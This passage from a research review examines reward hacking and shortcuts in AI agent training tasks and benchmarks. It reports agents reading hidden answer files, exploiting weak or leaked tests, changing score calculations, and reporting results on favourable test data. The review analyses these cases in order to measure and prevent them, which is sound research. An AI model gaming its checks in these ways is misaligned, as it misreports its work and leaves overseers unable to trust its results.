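The team then trained models directly on 371 examples of exploits, covering 13 types of flaw, and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited flaws about 25% of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. The two models were about equally able to find the flaws, so they differed in how readily they used them unprompted.

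In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two other models trained with reinforcement learning, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to hack a varied set of flawed coding environments. They also hacked new environments that were structured differently from those in training, which supports the idea that training can reinforce a general habit of looking for flaws. This doesn't contradict EleutherAI's result, because the models and the environments were both different.

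### Do agents take the cheapest route?

The argument for transfer rested on the assumption that anything trained on a score will use the regularity that earns it with the least effort. Roth and colleagues tested the effect of effort by hiding the answer to Wordle in six increasingly difficult ways. In the easiest version, the prompt told the agent which file held the answer. In the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many others. Agents used the answer less as it became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read it when they were told the location and never did when they had to look for it. Most models used the shortcuts more often when the games were made harder.

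Other things matter too. The vague warning roughly halved four agents' rates on the terminal tasks, although the folder was just as easy to open. In *BAITBENCH*, the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes ignored it on tasks with the same structure. On *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on the versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating may require an agent to understand a complicated program first.

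The unneeded web searches are the hardest case to reconcile with the premise. On a mathematics question, a search adds a step without improving the score, so it isn't a shortcut. The agent had learned to search on factual questions, where searching helped and the cue was always present. GRPO credits every step of a successful rollout equally, and nothing in the reward discouraged the agent from searching whenever it saw the cue.

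Training can strengthen whatever an agent does in the rollouts that score well, including habits that have nothing to do with the score. Even the weaker version of the premise, that training reinforces the easiest route an agent tries, is therefore too narrow. The effort a shortcut takes, the model's existing tendencies and the instructions it gets all affect how likely the shortcut is to appear in those rollouts. Designers still have a reason to look for artifacts, but they can't predict an agent's behavior just by finding the easiest way to pass.

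### From planted to unplanned shortcuts

Because researchers plant a shortcut in every task, these tests can't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary tasks. To measure that, researchers have to search existing environments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models were told to look for exploits in 1,860 terminal tasks. They found exploits in 409 of them (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

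If 22% of tasks have a flaw and agents use a planted one 16% of the time, spurious passes should make up about 3.5% of rollouts, assuming agents find and use accidental flaws as readily as planted ones. This estimate could be too high, because an accidental flaw may take much longer to discover than a folder that contains the full solution. It could also be too low, because an agent might recognize a planted shortcut as a test and leave it alone.

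*BAITBENCH*'s preliminary experiments show how much the setting can matter. Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on an existing open-source project in which agents improve the training of a small language model. None of the agents cheated, even when the researchers added pressure to get good results or set unattainable targets. There were only a few runs, and the project's instructions are unusually strict, but an estimate based on the planted tasks alone would still have been far off.

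Detectors like the program that monitors the "admin" folder also miss agents that pass by exploiting some other weakness in the task, so their rates are lower bounds. Contrast sets have the same limitation, because an expert can only change a cue that somebody already suspects.

Once an audit has found an accidental flaw, though, researchers can run a paired test by repairing the flaw in a copy of the task, checking that honest solutions still pass, and running the same agent on both versions. Suppose the pass rate is 60% with the flaw and 45% without it. With 64 rollouts of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 15-point gap could be chance. With 256 of each, the standard error is about 4 points, and the gap would be fairly clear evidence that the score depends on the flaw. There could be more spurious passes than the gap suggests, because an agent that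 can't use the flaw may do the work properly instead, so somebody would still have to read the rollouts to count them.

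## How the way tasks are written affects the shortcuts in them

If shortcuts come from the way people write tasks, task sets written in different ways should contain different amounts of shortcuts, or at least different kinds. Language researchers tested this early by comparing datasets made by different methods. For agents, most of the evidence comes from audits that each cover one or a few task sets.

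### Ten datasets made in three ways

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on only the hypotheses of ten inference datasets and grouped the datasets by how they were made. In elicited datasets, people read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. In judged datasets, a program paired the sentences and people chose the label. In recast datasets, software converted examples from other language tasks into labelled pairs.

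| Dataset | Method | Pairs | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | +34.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | +20.1 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | +6.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | +5.4 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
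| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | +21.1 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | +3.6 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

(The MultiNLI scores are from its development set, because its test labels are not public.)

Both elicited datasets show large gains, as expected if people who write a hypothesis to fit a given label leave clues to that label. But the second-largest gain is on SPR, a recast dataset whose hypotheses came from templates. Poliak and colleagues concluded that there was no general trend by construction method.

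The ranking of the datasets also depends on the measure. The classifier doubled the majority-class score on SNLI and raised it by only a third on SPR, but SPR's higher majority-class score left less room for improvement. With the correction for lucky guesses, about 53% of SNLI's hypotheses reveal their label, compared with 61% of SPR's.

Dataset size is a better predictor of gain than construction method. The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, and every dataset with 25,000 or more shows a gain. If size made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 210. On these four, the classifier always gave the most common label, possibly because it had too little training data to find a cue that did better. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that judging or recasting produces clean data.

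The method has a clearer effect on what the cues are. In SNLI, they are words that workers tend to use when they have to make up a false or merely possible caption. SPR's templates produce statements that someone in an event had a certain property, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". A reader can guess that this is true without a premise, because judges are usually aware of their own actions. In FN+, software replaced one word of a sentence with another, and a bad replacement can make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". A classifier could label that sentence correctly just by detecting the grammatical error.

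### The habits of people and of models

The shortcuts in a dataset can depend on who wrote it as well as on how it was written. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which they knew who wrote each example. In one test, they removed all the examples by five less productive writers from the training set, tested BERT on those examples, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They did this for five groups of writers per dataset.

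| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers' questions were harder than others'. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set. BERT's accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions weren't too hard in themselves, and BERT had needed training examples of how that person writes. In MultiNLI, the same change made little difference.

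MultiNLI nevertheless has strong artifacts, since a classifier that sees only the hypotheses gains 20 points. Its writers must share most of the habits that reveal the labels, probably because they all followed the same instructions. Geva and colleagues recommend putting different writers in the training and test sets, which exposes personal habits but leaves shared ones in both sets.

A language model that writes a whole dataset is like a single person writing every example. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral slightly changed versions of the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses and 72% on the human ones.

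The models repeated themselves far more than the workers had. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 contradictions. A simple classifier using only the ten best words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label.

Careless labeling does not explain these artifacts, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to exaggerate human writing habits, since a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, well above its score on SNLI itself. Other patterns may have come from the prompt, where the sample entailment began with "There". That word became a strong clue to entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's hypotheses but not in human-written ones.

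This is the best-controlled comparison of writers in either field, because the premises, the labels and nearly all the instructions stayed the same. It shows that the choice of writer can greatly affect the amount of artifacts. However, the models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used the models' raw output. A developer who varied the prompts or filtered out repetition would probably get fewer artifacts.

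### Three authoring pipelines for agent tasks

Developers create agent tasks in three main ways. Some mine them from software repositories, as SWE-bench does. In these tasks, a user of the program describes the bug and the programmer who fixes it writes the tests, usually without knowing that their work will become part of a benchmark.

For other tasks, contributors write a new instruction, starting state, tests and reference solution. Terminal-Bench works this way and has a guide for contributors.

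In the third kind, a language model produces the whole task from seed material. For *SETA*, Shen, Rainton and colleagues collected about 1,300 questions and answers from the web, such as how to find the name of the current wireless network from the command line. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned a question into a detailed specification. Another turned the specification into a task with a packaged computer system, a solution and tests. The team then ran each solution to see whether it passed the tests.

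The second agent's instructions were adapted from the guide for Terminal-Bench's contributors. Shen and colleagues wanted to produce training tasks, not compare authors, but their setup was close to Proebsting and Poliak's experiment because people and a model followed much the same guide.

### Exploitable terminal tasks by source

*Terminal Wrench* searched for exploits in tasks from five sources, including these two, so a rough comparison is possible. The table below shows how many tasks it confirmed as exploitable in each source. The last column shows how many each source would have if all five had the overall rate of 348 out of 1,968.

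| Source | Tasks | Exploitable | Rate | Expected at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 36 | 15.5% | 41.2 |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% | 35.4 |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% | 243.3 |

A chi-square test shows whether the rates differ by more than chance. If O is the observed number of exploitable tasks in a source, E the expected number and p the overall rate, then

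χ² = Σ (O − E)² / (E(1 − p)).

The sum is about 7.7, and Terminal-Bench Pro contributes 5.5 of it. With five sources, there are four degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a sum at least this large about 10% of the time. The differences between the sources aren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, where the threshold is 9.5.

But the test assumes that every task belongs to one source, and 108 tasks appear twice. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 of its 89 tasks with the original, and OpenThoughts-TB-dev shares 20. Without the duplicates, these three sources have 284 tasks, of which 42 (14.8%) are exploitable. Comparing this group with SETA and Terminal-Bench Pro gives a χ² of 7.1 on two degrees of freedom, and p falls to about 0.03. Because a reasonable regrouping changes the result this much, it is only weak evidence that the sources differ, and that evidence still comes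 mostly from Terminal-Bench Pro.

Even a clear difference between sources would not show that authorship caused it, because *Terminal Wrench* doesn't describe how each source produced its tasks. The safest comparison is between Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks people made by hand, and SETA, whose tasks were written by a model. The share of exploitable tasks is 1.8 points higher in SETA, but with only 89 hand-made tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points lower to 10 points higher. The data are consistent with no difference, and also with a share in SETA more than 1.5 times as high as in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

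There is no sign here of a gap as large as the one Proebsting and Poliak found, but they measured how well repeated cues predict a label, while *Terminal Wrench* counts tasks that an agent can pass improperly, whether or not the flaw recurs. SETA's tasks could therefore repeat the same few flaws many times without a larger share of them being improperly passable.

All the counts are lower bounds. Three models made more than 40,000 attempts, or about 22 per task, and a task counts only if a model found an exploit that survived a second round of attempts and further checks. A stronger agent, or more attempts, would presumably find more exploitable tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports exploits in 47 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks (53%), compared with the 14 (16%) confirmed here. That gap is far larger than any between the sources in the table,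 so how researchers search for exploits can affect the count more than where the tasks came from.

### Flaws in tasks mined from repositories

Audits of mined tasks show more clearly which kinds of flaws occur. *SWE-Bench+* compared an agent's passing fixes on SWE-bench with the fixes that the projects had adopted. The agent ran on GPT-4 and led the benchmark's public ranking at the time of the study, in 2024.

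| What the researchers found | Passing fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments state the solution | 82 | 33% |
| The fix is wrong | 32 | 13% |
| The fix is incomplete | 37 | 15% |
| The fix changes different files or functions | 9 | 4% |
| The fix is correct | 91 | 36% |

Both main flaws clearly come from the pipeline. People who report a bug often suggest a fix, which helps the project but gives away the solution to the task. The tests are weak because they only had to confirm one particular fix. In SWE-Gym, which has the same kind of source, the audit described earlier found that about 26% of passing fixes were wrong. That is close to the 31% with weak tests here, although the two teams used different standards.

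Counting only the 91 correct fixes lowers the agent's score from 12.5% to 4.0% of the 2,294 tasks. This drop slightly overstates the effect of the flaws, because 35 of the original passes were excluded earlier, when the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. In the 82 cases where the agent could read a solution in the issue, it might have fixed the bug without it. An evaluation that hides the comments from the agent would also leak fewer solutions.

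Solutions also appear in the issues of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed to remove flawed ones. Of the same agent's 112 passes there, 37 (again 33%) were on tasks whose issue stated the solution, and 25 were wrong or incomplete fixes. The reviewers had looked for vague issues and for tests that reject good work, so they did not screen out issues that state the solution.

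A mined task exists only because somebody published a fix, so the answer is older than the task and may be in a model's training data, even if the issue is edited. *BenchChecker* estimates how often models have trained on the answer. It first tests whether a model trained on a given project by asking it to complete passages that are common in that project, rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the project could complete each passage exactly 10% of the time, it would get seven or more out of 20 right only about 0.2% of the time. *BenchChecker* then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

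More than half of the fixes in six bug-fixing benchmarks are still in their projects' code. Removing the tasks that a model had probably seen lowered the ten leading entries' pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for entries from 2023 and 5% for entries from 2025, so newer models seem to depend less on having seen the fix.

The solution to a task may also be left somewhere in the environment. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that included CodeWorld, in which an agent has to build a feature of an existing program from a description. Copies of the finished feature remained in places such as leftover build files. In one early run, agents used these copies in 12.3% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.8% of those that earned a reward.

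Rollouts that used a copy made up 12.3% of all rollouts but 42.8% of rewarded ones, so they earned a reward about five times as often as the others. Honest success was rare on these tasks. In a screening test with eight attempts per task, 82% of the CodeWorld tasks had no successes. Rare successes earn the most credit in this kind of training, so a leak on hard tasks is especially likely to teach an agent to look for leaks. The team removed the copies it had identified and protected the test files, but reports no comparable figures for later runs.

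### When a strict test rewards memory

Mined tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of one particular fix, such as a function name that the issue doesn't include. In 26, the tests covered features that the issue didn't ask for.

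The second flaw shows that mining can produce a bad task even from a good pull request. One pull request repaired three separate bugs and included tests for all of them. The benchmark's task describes only one of the bugs, so an agent that fixes what the task asks for fails the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks the engineers chose because a strong model often failed them, not to the whole benchmark. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16%, which assumes that none of the other 362 tasks had such a flaw. An overly strict test is the opposite of a shortcut because it rejects correct work, but it gives an advantage to a model that has memorized the original fix. On one task, GPT-5.2 had to add an option that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and its reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the program's release notes. OpenAI counted 31 passes by GPT-5.2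 on tasks the company considered almost impossible to solve.

Recent scores suggest that such passes are now common. A table in *MACO-RL* lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. That is about 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or be good at predicting what a project's maintainers would test. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. Whichever explanations apply, a high score on these tasks is poor evidence of skill at following an issue.

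OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and said it would invest in tasks that experts write privately. Writing tasks privately can keep the answers out of training data, at least until someone publishes the tasks. But private tasks can still have weak tests, and their writers' habits can still create shortcuts.

### Checks before and during training

Developers increasingly combine pipelines and rely on checks to remove the flaws. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training models on coding tasks drawn from pull requests, from requests that employees made in their daily work, and from agents that read an existing program and write a task about one of its functions. If a pull request has no adequate issue, a language model writes one from the fix and is instructed to leave out details that would reveal the solution.

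Xiaomi then looks for tests that are too weak or too strict. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent gets all four attempts, the tests, and any reference fix. The second agent writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the test result. The tests may be too weak if they pass an attempt that the second agent judges wrong, and too strict if they fail one that it judges correct.

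Four attempts will reveal a common flaw but miss many rare ones. If agents take a shortcut in 5% of rollouts, four rollouts have only a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of showing it. Another check, which requires the tests to give the same results in eight reruns, has the same limitation. A test that fails at random 20% of the time would pass this check 17% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would pass it 66% of the time.

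To deal with leaked answers, Xiaomi deleted leftover build files and any project history later than the starting state, and blocked network access to published fixes. A separate agent then tried to break each environment, starting from exploits that earlier models had used. It found many routes that the clean-up had missed. The developers closed these and reran the agent until it found no more.

For office tasks, a program checks some of the yes-or-no grading criteria and a language model checks the rest. Xiaomi tests these lists of criteria with solutions designed to look right without doing the work, and adds criteria that penalise unwanted changes to other files.

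For most of the coding tasks, a grading model compares attempts during training and cancels the reward of any attempt it can show used a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, but with about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to 500 cases per step. The figure also excludes cases the grading model missed. It is much lower than the 12.3% in *MACO-RL*'s early run, but the models, tasks and counting methods all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how well the checks work.

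Xiaomi designed its security tasks to prevent mismatches between the instruction and the grader instead of searching for them. An agent must reproduce a known software fault, and the instruction and the grader both take the fault's type and location from the same technical report. This keeps the grader from checking for something that the instruction leaves out, a problem that arises when a user writes the issue and a programmer writes the tests.

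When one model writes the instruction, the solution and the tests, as in SETA, it can overlook the same requirement in both the solution and the tests, and running the solution against the tests won't reveal the omission.

### Amount and kind

How a set of tasks was written is a poor guide to how many shortcuts it contains. The strongest evidence that the method matters is Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, where replacing human writers with models raised the hypothesis-only score by 14 to 24 points. But datasets made by the same method also differ widely, as SNLI and MultiNLI do, and there is no clear difference between the terminal tasks written by people and those written by models. What developers do after writing the tasks can matter more, as BenchJack's repairs showed. Someone choosing a set of tasks would learn more from who has tried to break it, and how hard they tried, than from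 who wrote it.

The pipeline is a better guide to the kind of flaw. Solutions stated in the task description, copies of the fix left in the environment, and tests for features the description never requested all come from building a task out of records of finished work. A contributor who invents a task could still make similar mistakes, such as leaving the solution in the environment, but wouldn't inherit them from an old pull request.

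For model-written tasks, the text results predict flaws that recur across many tasks. This is still an inference, because the audits of agent tasks mostly checked different sets for different flaws. *Terminal Wrench* breaks down its exploits by type only for the whole collection, but its data are public and record each task's source. A researcher could therefore count the types by source and see whether SETA's flaws are more alike than those in the hand-made tasks.

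If the prediction is right, each kind of task should get different checks. For mined tasks, the priority would be to search for the published fix in the issue, the environment and the model's memory. For model-written tasks, it would be to count cues and types of flaw across the set, and to have a different model or a person write a held-out check. For contributed tasks, developers could follow Geva and colleagues and test agents on tasks by authors whose work was not in the training set.

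Finding out whether some pipelines produce more shortcuts than others would take a larger experiment. Researchers could send the same task ideas through each pipeline, then search each set of tasks for exploits with the same agents and the same number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 20%, they would need about 900 tasks from each pipeline, roughly ten times as many as Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains.

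## Whether realistic tasks contain fewer shortcuts

Realistic tasks can contain shortcuts. Many of SWE-bench's flaws, such as solutions stated in bug reports, came from the real records it was built from. Some people who build environments still expect realistic tasks to be harder to cheat on. Auriel argues in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* that real work has enough context and messy data that cheating isn't the easiest way to complete it.

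Realism covers several properties, and a task can have one without the others. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of how terminal agents cope with changed surroundings, scores each change from 1 to 5 on both occurrence plausibility (whether the condition could arise in practice) and realization fidelity (how faithfully the environment reproduces it). For example, a shoe shop's stock database could plausibly go offline for a minute. An environment that imitates this by returning the word "broken" would score high on plausibility and low on fidelity.

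### Five parts of realism

Real source material doesn't come from a single task writer, so it should contain fewer of a writer's habits, and its facts are consistent with each other. Invented material is often unusable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments had a solution within the step limit. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), argues that errors and contradictions in synthetic environments can teach agents spurious policies that fail in the real world.

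The answer to a real problem may already be public or in the model's memory, and invented material avoids this. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents trained in fictional worlds generated entirely by fixed rules, and their search skills carried over to real sources. But these worlds could still contain shortcuts. Making them more complex helped when the new questions resembled real ones, but could backfire when the complexity rewarded shortcuts.

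A workspace with more files and tools can hide an accidental clue, and a single routine is less likely to solve every task in it. But each extra file may contain an answer or part of the grader, as with the leftover build files in CodeWorld. Richer surroundings also don't remove every shortcut. The move to continuous navigation stopped blind agents but not agents without directions.

Longer tasks can also make shortcuts either less or more of a problem. Suppose a cue lets an agent guess each decision with 80% accuracy. It will get five decisions right only 33% of the time, so a long task is a good defence against such cues. But if an agent has a 2% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it has a 33% chance of taking at least one in 20 steps. Longer tasks also take more effort to do honestly, while a shortcut may take the same effort regardless of length.

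Real requests are often ambiguous. A vague request reveals less of the solution than a bug report that includes the fix, and an agent can't pass by matching phrases in the instruction to actions. But vagueness also makes it harder to write a grader that accepts all good work and rejects work that only appears to succeed. If a shoe shop's agent has to "sort out" a complaint, the grader might accept a polite message that changes nothing.

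Finally, tasks differ in how fully a grader can check the result. A program can compute the exact answer to one of RESYN's puzzles, but a report or a large code change usually gets only a partial check, which leaves more room for spurious solutions. Real use can expose errors that a short test would miss, as when a customer complains about getting the wrong shoes, but environments seldom include this feedback.

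These arguments concern both opportunity (whether a task contains a shortcut) and propensity (whether an agent takes it). Ambiguity can create a shortcut, and length can also make an agent more willing to use an existing one. Most experiments on realism measure only propensity.

### Longer chains and hidden checks

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides the most detailed evidence on task length. It tested 13 models on four families of tasks: preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. Agents had a command line and Python but no internet access. They worked either on single steps or on chains in which later steps need the output of earlier ones.

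A program outside the agent's reach recomputes the right answer, while a separate set of rules searches the agent's log for exploits. A run can therefore be correct and still count as reward hacking. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The exploit rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or dipped slightly at six and seven. At five steps, it averaged 8.1% on the full tasks and 2.3% on chains of small tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers.

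More steps alone would not produce this curve. If agents took a shortcut at every step with the same probability, a rate of 8.1% over five steps would imply about 1.7% per step. The overall rate would climb gradually, from 3% for two steps to 7% for four and 11% for seven.

Step five is also the first step in all four families whose result the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. The benchmark's explanation is that shortcuts become more attractive at this point. This is plausible, but the chains can't separate the effect of length from the effect of hidden checks. Agents also attempted each step on its own, so comparing exploit rates on step five alone with those in five-step chains would help to separate the two effects. The small tasks showed a similar trend with length even though an agent can check most of their answers, so length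 may have some effect of its own.

The samples are too small to settle this. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so there were 65 attempts per length across the 13 models. A rate of 8.1% is about five chains, and the 95% interval for five in 65 is 2.5% to 17%. Newer models have also replaced all 13, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The evidence on difficulty is stronger. Each step has a standard and a hard version, with the hard one having two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more misleading files. Successful runs without exploits took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard versions, and the average rate roughly doubled. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest rate.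 Both versions were meant to offer the same opportunities for exploits, so the increase is mainly evidence about the models' propensity to use them.

The benchmark also tested four protections, separately and together:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check after each step | 4.4% |
| No access to unneeded files | 4.1% |
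| Grader out of reach, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four protections worked independently, together they would leave a rate of about 1.3%, so the combination did at least as well as expected. Agents succeeded about as often with all four protections (82.8%) as without them (83.2%). Hardening kept the work just as realistic but removed the material that had made the workspace easy to exploit.

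The unprotected version was meant to copy common practice in public benchmarks, where grading files are often in the agent's workspace. But it also contained decoy files, so 6.5% may overstate the rate for ordinary benchmarks.

Long sessions can encourage shortcuts even in a very artificial task. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models could remember earlier games, and the answers were in a hidden file. They often played several games before finding the file, but after reading it once, they almost always read it again. One likely reason is that they only had to search for it once. Two other models never read the file in this setup.

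### Historical, synthetic and fictional rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares environments based on real and invented source material. Each environment describes a set of rules and a way of scoring outcomes, and a model has to write a plan that scores well. Another model identifies the actions in the plan and simulates their results. The researchers looked for loopholes, meaning plans that comply with the text of the rules but defeat their purpose.

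The 72 environments fall into three groups:

- The 32 historical ones use real regulations from before the authorities closed known loopholes.
- For the 20 synthetic ones, a language model wrote new rules around a chosen type of loophole, and people checked and revised them.
- The 20 fictional ones are the synthetic environments moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy. A language model rewrote the text but kept the constraints, actions, simulation rules and rewards.

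The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO and 60 rollouts per environment. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it, so the model had to find another. The training prompts never asked for loopholes. Liu and colleagues then measured recall:

recall = (known loopholes that the model found) / (all known loopholes).

They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that had the same number of attempts but didn't change the model:

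| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Independent attempts | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolving a population of plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

Recall measures only the share of listed loopholes that a model finds, so the top row doesn't show that real rules contain more loopholes. Suppose a real regulation has 40 loopholes, but the authorities have noticed and listed only ten, and a model finds six of those. An invented rule has three, its author planted and listed two, and the model finds one of those. Recall is 60% for the real rule and 50% for the invented one. The real rule's recall would still be 60% if the ten listed loopholes were the only ones it had.

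Among the trained model's distinct plans, 12.8% of those for historical rules matched no known loophole, compared with 34.2% for synthetic rules and 32.6% for fictional ones. These figures don't show that invented rules have more unplanned loopholes, because a plan can also fail to match if it wouldn't work or if the list of known loopholes for that environment is short.

Another possible explanation for the high recall on historical rules is that the model has read about them and their later amendments, which would help it find loopholes that the authorities had already closed. Rewriting the historical rules as fiction, as the researchers did with the synthetic ones, would test this.

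The comparison between synthetic and fictional rules is much better controlled, because only the story changes. With reinforcement learning, recall differed by 0.1 points. With the other methods, it was 4 to 16 points higher for the fictional rules. The story can therefore affect what a model finds, and the near-tie with reinforcement learning might be a coincidence. This comparison can't show whether realism changes the number of loopholes, because both versions contain the same ones by design.

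However, realistic rules may be better for training a model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on historical rules and tested it on the invented ones. Its best version had a recall more than 15 points higher than that of a model trained on the invented rules, though choosing the best of several versions exaggerates the gain somewhat. The researchers suggest that real regulations have several interacting weaknesses, so the model has to keep adapting after one is closed, while it has little left to learn from invented rules once it has found the planted loophole.

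The model in this study wrote plans and had no tools. Another model judged which loopholes the plans matched, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. Even so, the simulation is very different from a setting where an agent has to carry out its plan.

### Research code as its authors left it

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGENT4SCI, in which agents try to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems, such as predicting carbon levels or detecting dead trees. A pilot kept all the disorder of real research software. The agent received the paper, code and data as originally released, and it reported its own score.

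On five of 12 tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation severely. It reported results on a favourable part of the test data, used test data to make choices during development, changed the score calculation, or submitted fixed outputs. The researchers point out that none of this requires malicious intent. Official research code often lacks a clear definition of the metric, a fixed split between training and test data, or a complete evaluation program. Human researchers can fill these gaps using the paper and the customs of their field, but an agent trying to raise its score may fill them in whatever way does so.

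The team then turned each project into a standard environment. They reproduced the published result, fixed the data splits and had two reviewers check every task. Three of the 20 benchmarks needed a training program that their authors hadn't released. During a run, the agent saw only training and validation data. A separate agent tested the submitted model on hidden data, and an auditing agent checked the log for signs of cheating.

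The four agents attempted 25 tasks under this protocol, and the auditors flagged no runs. Agents from three model families re-audited half the runs and reached the same verdicts. They also identified every known case of cheating from the pilot. The tasks were still solvable, since at least one agent improved on the published result in each of the 20 benchmarks.

The pilot had only 12 tasks, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. But even a 15% rate would be unlikely to produce zero cases in about a hundred combinations of agent and task, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The protocol directly prevents much of what went wrong in the pilot. The agent never sees the test data, so it can't select favourable test examples, and another program calculates the official score, so the agent can't alter it.

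The choice of tasks may also help explain why no run was flagged. At one conference, only ten of 497 candidate benchmarks passed the team's filters, which included requirements for usable data and evaluation. The final tasks may therefore have been cleaner than typical research code from the start. An auditor can also miss a new kind of shortcut, so the lack of flagged runs doesn't prove that there were no shortcuts.

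The scientific problems were still real after the clean-up. Like the hardening of tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the clean-up changed what the agent could access and who measured its success. Raw research code is realistic partly because its evaluation is incomplete, but an environment can evaluate the agent more fully without making the science less realistic.

### Environments that look artificial

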